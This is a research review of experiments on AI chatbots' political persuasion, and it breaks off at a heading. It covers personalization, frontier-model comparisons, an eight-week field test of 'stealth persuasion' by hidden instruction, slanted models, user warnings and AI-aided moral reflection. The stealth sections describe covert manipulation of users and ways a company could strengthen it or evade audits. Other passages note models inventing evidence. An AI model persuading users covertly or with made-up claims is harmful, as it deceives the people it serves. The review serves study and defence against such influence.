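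Matz and colleagues (2024) got a more positive result when ChatGPT tailored messages to people's personality or political ideology. According to the summary in *Tailored to you* by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), people found these messages more persuasive and were willing to pay or donate more. But some of the messages were advertisements, and people may differ more in what they want from a product than in which argument about a policy convinces them. Finding a message persuasive is also different from changing one's mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes and cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language changed trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

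All these studies tested the effect of giving the model facts about a person in advance. Even without such facts, a model can respond to what the person writes during a conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure what the advance facts add to whatever the model learns as they talk. Responding to what people say could matter much more, and it may explain part of the advantage that conversations have over single messages and lists of facts. To isolate this effect, researchers could show some participants replies that the model had written to somebody else.

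### Personalization over several days

A chatbot that remembers its users might gain influence slowly, which an experiment with a single conversation can't measure. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Depending on the condition, the chatbot had no information about the person, a profile from a long questionnaire, or summaries of the earlier conversations.

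Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day and judged it more competent and useful, but personalization did not detectably affect any of these ratings. After the first conversation, people with a personalized chatbot were 0.35 to 0.41 SD less inclined to take its advice. The gap then narrowed, especially for those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. However, the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, and people were wary of its advice too. Both personalized versions had instructions for tailoring their replies, which the researchers acknowledge may explain the difference.

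People also revealed more about themselves as the five days went on, and this increase was fastest with the chatbot that had memory. The result was exploratory, and people's own ratings of how much they disclosed did not show it. If the result holds, memory would help a chatbot collect the information needed for personalization. But the study measured attitudes to advice, not political opinions, and five days is short compared with months of ordinary use.

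### More advanced models

The UK experiments ended in May 2025, and companies have since released much stronger models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 Americans. The models argued about a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour, or about whether immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The researchers measured the change in the percentage of people in favor, not the change in individual ratings on a 0–100 scale.

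In their second experiment, in November 2025, each model argued against the participant's existing view. It had either a plain instruction to persuade or the same instruction to give facts that had worked best in the UK. The effects, in percentage points of participants, were:

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to give facts | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
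| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude models are the most persuasive and Grok the least. Grok's low ranking is fairly secure, since Grok also came last or nearly last in their August experiment. Claude's lead depends on the instructions. GPT-5 had the higher estimate with the plain instruction, and the two were practically equal when each model had the instruction that suited it best. The standard errors are also large, at two to five points, partly because the effects varied with the issue and the side the model argued for.

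Surprisingly, GPT-5 was less persuasive when it had to give facts, although the same instruction had made GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 more persuasive in the UK. The drop doesn't seem to be due to chance, since in August the instruction also reduced GPT-4.1's effect, from 17.1 to 12.7 points. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to do something concrete, such as calling their representative, and opinions changed more in conversations with such appeals. The appeals may not have caused the larger change, because a model may suggest action only once a person seems convinced. Still, the instruction that works best for one generation of models evidently doesn't always work best for the next.

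Chen and colleagues also conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, because the new models beat campaign videos and an older Claude model in an earlier study did not. In August, for instance, the new models raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. But comparing effects between experiments is risky. They tested Grok 4 in both of their experiments, and its effect on the same tuition question was 18.8 points in August and 12.0 in November. In August it argued for the policy with everyone, while in November it argued against whatever the person already believed.

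The estimates from May 2025 therefore only partly apply to stronger models. The figure of 1.6 points per tenfold increase applies to models that differ almost only in pre-training. Newer models also differ in post-training, and the effect of size could have been zero among the commercial models of 2025. In the 2026 contests with expert human persuaders, leading models moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 11.8 for the best unmodified model in the UK experiments. This difference does not suggest a sudden jump in persuasiveness, although the issues and the length of the conversations differed.

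The small benefit of personal data could grow too, if newer models use it better or draw on months of earlier conversations. Researchers could track these changes more reliably by including one unchanged older model in every new experiment, which would show how much of any difference in results comes from the models and how much from the study.

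## Whether the effects appear in ordinary use

Nearly all the effects described so far come from studies that paid people to discuss an issue the researchers had chosen. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped run the 2025 policy experiments, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that people may not hold such long, fact-filled conversations voluntarily.

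*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) draws on the political scientist John Zaller's idea that a person must receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded. Survey experiments make sure that almost everyone receives the message, so they mainly measure acceptance. In ordinary use, people may never receive the message, or may receive it and not accept it.

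### An eight-week field experiment

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. The episode was crude and people noticed it at once, but a company could instruct its chatbot to be more discreet. Velez and colleagues tested the effect of such *stealth persuasion*, in which a chatbot slips arguments into conversations about other things. They compared it with *overt persuasion*, a conversation devoted to changing the person's view.

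In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a new chatbot. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5, and it had web search, voice and the other usual features. People could import a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. For four weeks the researchers paid them to do tasks on it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that they would get used to it. Then the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

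- **Stealth (1,422 people).** For eight weeks the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income (UBI). When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, it was to add one or two sentences on UBI, at most once per conversation.
- **Overt (632 people).** These people used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, an AI then openly argued against their view on UBI in a single conversation.
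- **Control (1,106 people).** These people used the unmodified chatbot and had a conversation about autumn in the final survey.

All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations on any subject. In each group, 81% answered the final survey, so uneven dropout is not a concern.

The researchers chose UBI to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money. AI companies also have some interest in the subject, since people often propose UBI as a remedy for job losses caused by AI.

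After eight weeks, the stealth arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 SD (−0.000 to 0.069). The one overt conversation moved it by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much. The stealth effect equals 0.05 points on a five-point scale, the same as the effect of one campaign advertisement. When opinion was counted as a yes-or-no vote, the stealth arguments shifted it by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) and the overt conversation by 21.

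The stealth result is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which checks for movement in the intended direction alone. None of the seven weekly surveys during the trial showed a detectable effect, and the estimates did not grow over time. The evidence that the stealth arguments had any effect is therefore weak, but there is much stronger evidence that any effect was small, because even the top of the interval is less than a fifth of the overt effect.

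### Taking the small effect apart

The chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. People in this group averaged 65 conversations, so if the mentions had been spread at random, about nine in ten people would have seen at least one. Only 60% did, because people differ widely in how often they talk about money and work.

After five weeks the chatbot had reached only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggestions for economic questions on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks without these changes.

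A mention was also not always an argument. When the chatbot was supposed to oppose UBI, it often began by acknowledging the benefits. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the stealth group raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the intent-to-treat effect by this share gives the effect on the people it reached:

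0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The researchers' more exact estimate is 0.068 SD (0.000 to 0.136). This calculation preserves the random comparison, whereas leaving out the people who never heard an argument would not. It assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot took the side it was instructed to take. If weak mentions of that side also had an effect, 0.068 is too high.

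Limited reach explains only part of the gap. If the people reached had shifted as much as those in the overt group, the average effect would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 SD, five times what the researchers found.

One reason the arguments achieved so little is that they were short. The sentences naming UBI came to a typical total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words in the overt chat. Another reason is time. The researchers measured the overt effect within minutes, but many people in the stealth group had last heard an argument weeks before. Velez and colleagues checked this by looking at people who had recently had a conversation that offered a natural opening for UBI. The effects are in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets:

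| Last opening before the final survey | People | Effect of assignment | Effect on people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 (0.035) | 0.14 (0.05) |
| Within 7 days | 1,834 | 0.059 (0.021) | 0.087 (0.030) |
| Everyone, with or without an opening | 2,566 | 0.034 (0.018) | 0.068 (0.035) |

On these estimates, three things account for the tenfold gap. A recent stealth argument had about two-fifths of the effect of an overt conversation (0.14 against 0.36). Across the whole group, where many of the arguments were older, the effect on people reached was half that size. And only half the people were reached at all:

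0.36 × 0.39 × 0.49 × 0.50 ≈ 0.034

The researchers did not plan this breakdown in advance, and people who had discussed money or work the day before may differ from the rest in other ways. The true value behind the 0.14 estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.24. But the breakdown suggests that a company able to time its arguments for the days before a vote would have a larger effect than the headline figure implies.

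The researchers also tested whether people who heard more arguments changed their views more. To predict how many openings for persuasion each person would offer, they replayed that person's earlier conversations with the hidden instruction added. The third of people with the most predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The effect was no larger in the top third. The researchers take this as a sign that the arguments did little even when people heard them.

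That test is too weak to settle much. The stealth group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations, so if each had contributed equally, each would have added about 0.03 SD. The top third had only one more of these conversations than the bottom third, so the expected difference between them was also about 0.03 SD, which the experiment could not have detected. The data rule out an effect close to 0.36 SD for each extra conversation, but they can't show whether the effects of ten or twenty short arguments would accumulate.

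### What users noticed

People in the stealth group gave the chatbot higher ratings for trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and for being biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend and less inclined to keep using it, both by 0.11 SD. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying this would risk losing customers.

The differences are small, about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and most users probably noticed nothing. By comparison, the overt conversation raised the chatbot's rating for trying to persuade by 1.55 SD. People in the stealth group trusted the chatbot about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. But they were paid to hold ten conversations a week, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped using the chatbot if they hadn't been paid.

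A company that uses its chatbot for stealth persuasion is more likely to be caught by outsiders than by its users. The persuasion must show up in the chatbot's answers, so anyone who regularly sends it the same questions could see those answers change. The experiment did not test such audits. They would work best against an instruction that applies to everyone, and less well against one that, as in this experiment, depends on what the chatbot knows about the person.

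### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

A chatbot has its best chance to persuade when the user brings up politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in a broad sense, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for.

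Political topics were also rare in conversations with the field experiment's chatbot. About 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion, while 4.5% were about everyday money and work. A company trying to covertly change users' views on abortion would have had far fewer opportunities than the researchers had for UBI.

The share of people who have such conversations is larger than these shares of conversations, though. If 0.51% of conversations concern elections, then up to 40% of people who hold 100 conversations will have at least one about an election. The true figure is lower because people interested in politics, who also tend to have the firmest opinions, have a disproportionate share of these conversations.

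The September figures also come from a quiet period. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of other Anthropic data, also found that users mostly get information rather than recommendations, and that they seek more of it near elections. It quotes a *New York Times* report about voters who photographed their ballots and asked a chatbot to help fill them in.

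So people seem to ask chatbots how to vote in the same contests where, judging by the election experiments, they are easiest to persuade. A voter who has never heard of a judge would have little resistance to a slanted answer about that judge, and would read it just before voting.

### Whether survey experiments overstate the danger

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He thinks being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention or changing a view they already hold.

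Campaigns that used AI to text voters before the midterms have run into this problem. CBS News reports that such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the voters it texted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if everyone who replied moved by ten points, the average shift across all 100,000 would be 0.17 points.

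Whether that is a failure depends on the cost. Chen, Kalla and colleagues combined survey experiments with a simulated campaign so that their estimates would include the cost of reaching people. Simon reports that they put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional methods. On those figures, AI makes persuasion somewhat cheaper but doesn't transform it.

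Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI persuasion has had no detectable effect in the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

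This evidence counts against very large effects but can't reveal small ones. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error in one direction could easily hide a one-point effect in the other. The advertisements and most of the foreign operations also relied on videos and posts, whereas the large effects in experiments came from conversations. Private conversations that push some voters left and others right could change many votes without showing up in the totals.

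Larger effects than those in the field experiment are also possible. The researchers tested a single restrained instruction on one issue, using ordinary models not trained to persuade. A company could train its model to persuade, have it argue at greater length or have it favor certain sources in web searches. It could also draw on years of contact with a user instead of a few months. Each of these might increase the effect, though a company whose model argues more forcefully is easier to catch.

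Other features of the trial probably made persuasion easier than it would normally be. People's views on the topic were easy to change, and the payments and added prompts led to conversations that would not otherwise have happened. Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters enrolled. Those assigned to a group were more likely to be Democrats than registered voters in general, and 83% of them had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of registered voters.

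One comparison in the paper suggests that the usual survey samples also inflate the effect of overt conversations. Before the trial, the researchers had about 1,000 people on Prolific talk with one of the same two models about UBI or with an AI about something unrelated. DeepSeek moved their opinions by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82, compared with 0.36 among the registered voters. Part of the gap may exist because the voters had answered a question about UBI every week and had settled on an answer. But if the gap reflects who signs up for paid surveys, estimates from Prolific would have to be reduced by a third or more to apply to voters.

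Both sides accept that a chatbot can persuade someone who is willing to discuss the subject, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. Survey experiments exaggerate what a company could achieve by quietly adding a line to its chatbot's instructions. They are a better guide to political conversations that users start, which become common only around elections. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) adds that persuasion includes building relationships, holding attention and changing what people find acceptable to discuss. Almost no experiment has measured these, so AI's overall influence could be larger or smaller than either side thinks.

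### Slanted models with no instruction to persuade

A chatbot may also influence people without anyone intending it, if its ordinary answers lean to one side. Such a slant would affect its answers to every political question, so it could reach far more people than arguments about a single policy.

In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants formed opinions on political topics while using a model with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade. On topics that conservatives usually favor, Democrats who used the liberal model ended up less supportive than Democrats who used the neutral one, and those who used the conservative model ended up more supportive. Republicans who used the conservative model did not differ detectably from those who used the neutral one. Only about 6% of participants asked the model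 for its opinion, so the slant worked mainly through how the model presented information.

Participants also divided up a public budget, and their allocations moved toward the model's side. According to the summary in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), the slanted models used the same persuasion techniques but framed the choice differently, for example in terms of security or fairness. The 2025 study itself tested chatbots that seemed neutral but framed budget questions around a value such as fiscal conservatism. It concluded that such framing can shape people's judgments without false claims or open partisanship.

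In these experiments the researchers added the slant, but *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of the leanings that models already have. Participants saw whether a chat box was available for a topic but not which model it contained or which way the researchers expected them to move. The study found that models influence political attitudes. According to the study, this influence is easy to miss because a model that leans left on average may lean right on climate policy, so researchers have to measure its position on each topic before they can predict which way users will move.

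In all three studies, people considered political questions because the researchers asked them to. The studies show that a slanted model can persuade people without being instructed to, but not how much it changes the views of people who ask a chatbot about politics a few times a year. Researchers could measure this in a field experiment like the one on UBI, by giving people models with different slants and surveying the participants' views on many issues.

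### Warnings

In the 2024 experiment, participants who recognized that the model was biased were influenced almost as much as those who didn't. This comparison can't show whether awareness helps, because people who spot a bias differ in other ways from those who don't. Researchers have since tested the effect of awareness by randomly assigning people to receive a warning.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs about the economy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to talk each person out of one of these beliefs, with instructions not to make up evidence. Beforehand, some people read nothing and others read one of three notices. Agreement with the belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell as follows:

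| Notice before the conversation | Fall in agreement | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| AI may be biased, with no direction given | No detectable difference from none | |
| ChatGPT's training data lean against the person's own party | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| The same, plus the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The researchers tailored the strongest notice to each party. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. After this notice, 22% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 34% without a notice. Transcripts show that people who read the notice stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

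A general warning did reduce persuasion in a later study, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a model argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions, usually against the person's own view. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. Also telling people which side the model would argue made no detectable difference.

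Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (37% to 60%), but this figure is an average of percentages and depends on how they combined the results. On a 0–100 scale, people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, and the warnings reduced opinion change by 2.1 points, which would be about a quarter. The two calculations differ because opinions moved much further on some topics than on others, and the same number of points is a larger percentage of a small change. It is safer to say that the warnings reduced persuasion by between a quarter and a half.

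The two general warnings may have had different results because they were worded differently. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that AI may be biased despite its designers' efforts, which suggests an honest mistake. Orchinik and Rand told people that someone may have instructed the AI to manipulate them. Psychologists have long found that people resist more when they recognize an attempt to persuade them. But the topics and measures also differed, and nobody has compared the two wordings in one experiment.

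Both studies measured opinions right after the conversation, while the warning was fresh in people's minds. People can also infer from a warning that the researchers expect them to resist, so some of the reduction could be a demand effect. In daily use, people would see the same notice hundreds of times and might stop reading it. The stealth experiment did not test this, although everyone in it had agreed at the start to possible "exposure to persuasive information".

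Warnings can also make people less receptive to good arguments. The model in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was told to be truthful and argued for the view of most economists, so the people it failed to persuade mostly kept a mistaken belief. The strongest warning also made participants slightly less trusting of AI chatbots and less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI generally, but they did not test whether warned participants could tell sound arguments from misleading ones. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning both the warning and the accuracy of the model's claims. A useful warning would make false claims less persuasive without reducing the persuasiveness of true claims as much.

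## What the findings imply for moral reflection with AI help

People most need to stay open to good arguments and resist bad ones when they are working out what they value. Some philosophers think humanity should spend a very long time on that question before it does anything it can't undo, and they expect AI to help. How well this would go depends partly on how people respond when an AI argues with them, which the persuasion experiments measure.

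### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent catastrophes to a very low level. It could then stop to consider "what we truly desire" (quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*). Ord calls this period the *long reflection*. Proposed lengths range from centuries to perhaps a million years, according to the *Long reflection* entry on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement.

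William MacAskill, a philosopher who has promoted the idea with Ord, explained the case for patience in a 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. Stars will keep burning for trillions of years, so even a million years of thought would be a short delay, while a small moral mistake could lead to a great loss. Some utilitarians want people to have the best possible experiences, while others want people to get what they prefer. Today both groups favor much the same things, such as better health. But a society with far more advanced technology could pursue either aim to its limit, and the two results might look nothing alike.

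MacAskill wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy during this period. They would offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people kept the final judgment about right and wrong, at least at first. He thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. He also thought history was very unlikely to follow such an orderly plan.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal, a society on track for a near-best future even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Such a society would keep many options open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organize its debates so that better arguments win over time. The persuasion experiments are most relevant to this last condition.

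Critics of the long reflection, including Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson, doubt that it could be a separate stage. Almost eliminating the risk of catastrophe would require large, irreversible decisions about global government, space settlement and changes to the human mind, the same decisions the reflection was supposed to inform. If the critics are right, people will have to settle such questions while the dangers continue, with whatever AI they have at the time, which would make evidence about present-day chatbots more relevant.

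### Arguments that persuade but are wrong

MacAskill's plan relies on people to judge the arguments an AI gives them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, was among the first to question whether they could. Image-recognition systems can fail badly on pictures unlike those in their training data, and Dai suspected that human values have a similar weakness. If so, an AI that was trying to help could still make a moral argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a related danger, that persuasive AI could do serious harm even after developers had solved alignment in a narrow sense.

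Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation, where he thought attackers would have an advantage. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the view, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and there is no simple test for that.

In the UK policy experiments of 2025, researchers could train a model to pick persuasive replies because they had thousands of records of how far people's opinions had moved. Nobody has comparable records of whether people were right to change their minds.

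### How much of this the experiments support

There is strong evidence that AI can argue people into bad conclusions as well as good ones, at least among adults who agree to a conversation and have no firm view on the subject. When GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it rebutted them. Models that argued from opposing moral principles also pushed people's judgments of the same dilemmas in different directions.

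People with firm views may react differently. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* reports a 336-person experiment. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that moderates open to other people's arguments were the easiest to convince. People with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. This analysis was exploratory, but if the pattern is real, people with strong commitments would resist an AI's good arguments as well as its bad ones.

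The worry also depends on the changes lasting. In the policy experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month and 14% after five to ten months. Even this small remaining effect could matter if conversations repeatedly moved people in the same direction.

Finally, the worry assumes that people don't filter out what is false. Participants in the contests between AI and human persuaders could not tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones, but that result is about factual claims. A moral argument can go wrong even if all its facts are correct, because a step doesn't follow or because its principle has other consequences that the person would reject. Fact-checking an AI's answers would not catch these errors, and none of the studies reviewed here tested whether people notice them. They may not, since ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge dilemma influenced Americans as much without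 reasons as with them.

### If the conversation happens every month

Nearly all the experiments measured one conversation, but someone who relies on an AI adviser will have many. A simple model shows how the effects could add up. Suppose a person discusses the same question with a chatbot once a month, and each conversation moves the person's opinion 10 points toward the chatbot's side. Suppose also that 40% of the accumulated shift survives each month. The shift then develops as follows:

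| Conversation | Shift right after, in points | Shift one month later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 6.5 |
| In the long run | 16.7 | 6.7 |

The shift stops growing once each month's fading cancels the next conversation's push. If P is the shift right after a conversation, g is the push and r is the share that survives a month, this happens when

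P = r × P + g, so P = g / (1 − r) = 10 / 0.6 ≈ 16.7

On these assumptions, twelve monthly arguments have little more effect than three, and most of that effect disappears within a few months of the last one.

However, the ten-month follow-up suggests that fading is not steady and that part of the shift may last much longer. If 14% of each 10-point shift never fades, every conversation leaves a permanent shift of 1.4 points. If the rest fades at the faster rate estimated earlier, the total shift right after the twelfth conversation would be 29 points instead of 17, and it would keep growing. After five years it would reach 96 points, which is more than most people could move on a 0–100 scale. The assumption that each conversation adds another 10 points must therefore fail eventually, and probably early, because the chatbot would run out of new arguments and the person would have less room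 to move.

The only field evidence on repetition comes from the eight-week stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues, and it is too weak to settle whether effects accumulate. People with more opportunities to be persuaded were no more persuaded. But the arguments were only a sentence or two in chats about something else, while the model is about full conversations on the question itself.

To test directly whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, researchers could have an AI openly argue for the same side once a month for a year, and compare the people it talked to with people who had only one such conversation. If the shift in attitudes leveled off after three or four conversations, repetition would add little to the danger of a single one. If it kept growing, how much of the shift lasts would matter far more than how large it was at first.

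### One adviser or many

A society's view also depends on whether its members are all pushed the same way. Suppose each AI adviser moves its users' opinions by about 2 points, roughly what was left of a policy conversation after five to ten months, and the direction varies from one adviser to the next. If k advisers have equal numbers of users, the typical shift in society's average opinion is

shift = 2 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

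Here ρ is the correlation between the advisers' leanings. It is 0 if they lean independently of one another and 1 if they all lean the same way. The formula gives these shifts, in points:

| Number of advisers | Independent leanings (ρ = 0) | Partly shared leanings (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The pushes from a hundred independent advisers nearly cancel, but a single adviser moves the average opinion by the full 2 points. If opinions average 50 with a standard deviation of 25, a 2-point shift raises the share of people above the midpoint from 50% to about 53%, enough to decide a close referendum.

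If the advisers partly lean the same way, adding more of them soon stops helping. This seems more realistic, since companies train their models on much of the same text. In the election experiments, for example, different models all made more false claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. A market with many chatbot brands may therefore protect users less than people would expect.

The model assumes that people don't influence each other, that everyone is equally easy to move, and that users don't choose advisers who already agree with them. If users do choose such advisers, the pushes could still cancel in the average while driving people further apart. Cancellation protects decisions that depend on the average, such as a referendum, but it doesn't improve anyone's moral thinking, since each person has still moved 2 points for no good reason.

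### AI that helps people think

An AI can also help people reflect without arguing for an answer. Researchers have tested this with individuals and with groups, though in much smaller numbers than they have tested persuasion.

Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to make people more aware that their beliefs might be wrong. They randomly assigned 400 Americans to a 12-minute conversation with GPT-4.1 about either intellectual humility or an unrelated topic (health care, firefighters or pets). In the humility conversation, people explained the idea in their own words, applied it to given situations, and then came up with situations of their own. The model replied in 20 to 40 words and ended each reply with one open question.

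Participants rated six statements about themselves, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong," on a seven-point scale. The average rating rose by 0.26 points after the conversation about humility and by 0.07 in the control group, an effect of 0.19 points. Two weeks later, among the 346 people who returned, the effect was still 0.19.

Mahjabin and Baten report a standardized effect of 0.46, but they appear to have divided by the standard deviation of the changes in people's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation of the starting scores, which is how most effects in this report are standardized, gives about 0.25 SD. The immediate and later estimates are identical, but the difference between them has a margin of error of 0.09 points either way, so almost half the effect could have faded.

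A more basic problem is that the chatbot taught people what the questionnaire then asked about. The chatbot's instructions listed "willingness to revise beliefs based on strong evidence" as something participants should learn, and one questionnaire item asked whether they reconsider their opinions when they see new evidence. People may have learned to describe themselves as humble without changing how they think. Mahjabin and Baten point out that researchers have no good behavioral test of general humility.

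Even a real increase in humility could have mixed results, because someone readier to admit mistakes is easier to correct but might also be easier to mislead. Researchers could test this by giving people the humility conversation first and then having a second AI argue for a true claim or a false one. If they were more persuaded by both kinds of argument than people who hadn't had the conversation, it would have made them more persuadable without making them wiser.

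#### Statements a group can accept

The Habermas Machine, an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps groups find common ground. A team at Google DeepMind presented it in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
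2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group one or more of the winning drafts.
5. The members vote and write criticisms, which the system uses to draft revised statements for another vote.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Members endorsed the AI's statements more than those written by human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, a modest lead if an even split would be 50%. The groups were also less divided afterwards. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the versions revised after the criticisms gave minority views somewhat more than their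 proportional weight.

The outcome depends on how the system combines people's views, as an invented group of five shows. Suppose the system predicts that the members would rate two drafts as follows, out of 10:

| Draft | Each of four members | Fifth member | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |

Draft A has the highest average and would also win a majority vote, since four of the five members prefer it, but a rule that protects the least satisfied member would select draft B. DeepMind researchers tried both the averaging and protective rules in an earlier system. Neither rule is neutral, so whoever sets the rule makes a moral choice before the group starts talking.

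Agreement may not be the right target. A statement that everyone can accept may be fair, but it may also be vague or wrong. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes a criticism by the philosopher Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not think people should steer a discussion toward consensus, and that a system built to produce consensus may conflict with real deliberation. The machine's technique also resembles the one that made models more persuasive in the UK policy experiments. In both cases, one model writes several candidate texts and another picks the one it predicts people will respond to best.

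In a sample matched to the UK population, separate groups shifted toward the same position on certain topics. The discussions could have helped each group independently find the same good reasons, or a bias in the AI mediator could have shifted every group slightly in the same direction. Running the same discussions with mediators built on different models would help to distinguish these explanations. A shift that appeared with every mediator would be more likely to come from the participants' own reasons.

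#### Better answers, weaker judgment

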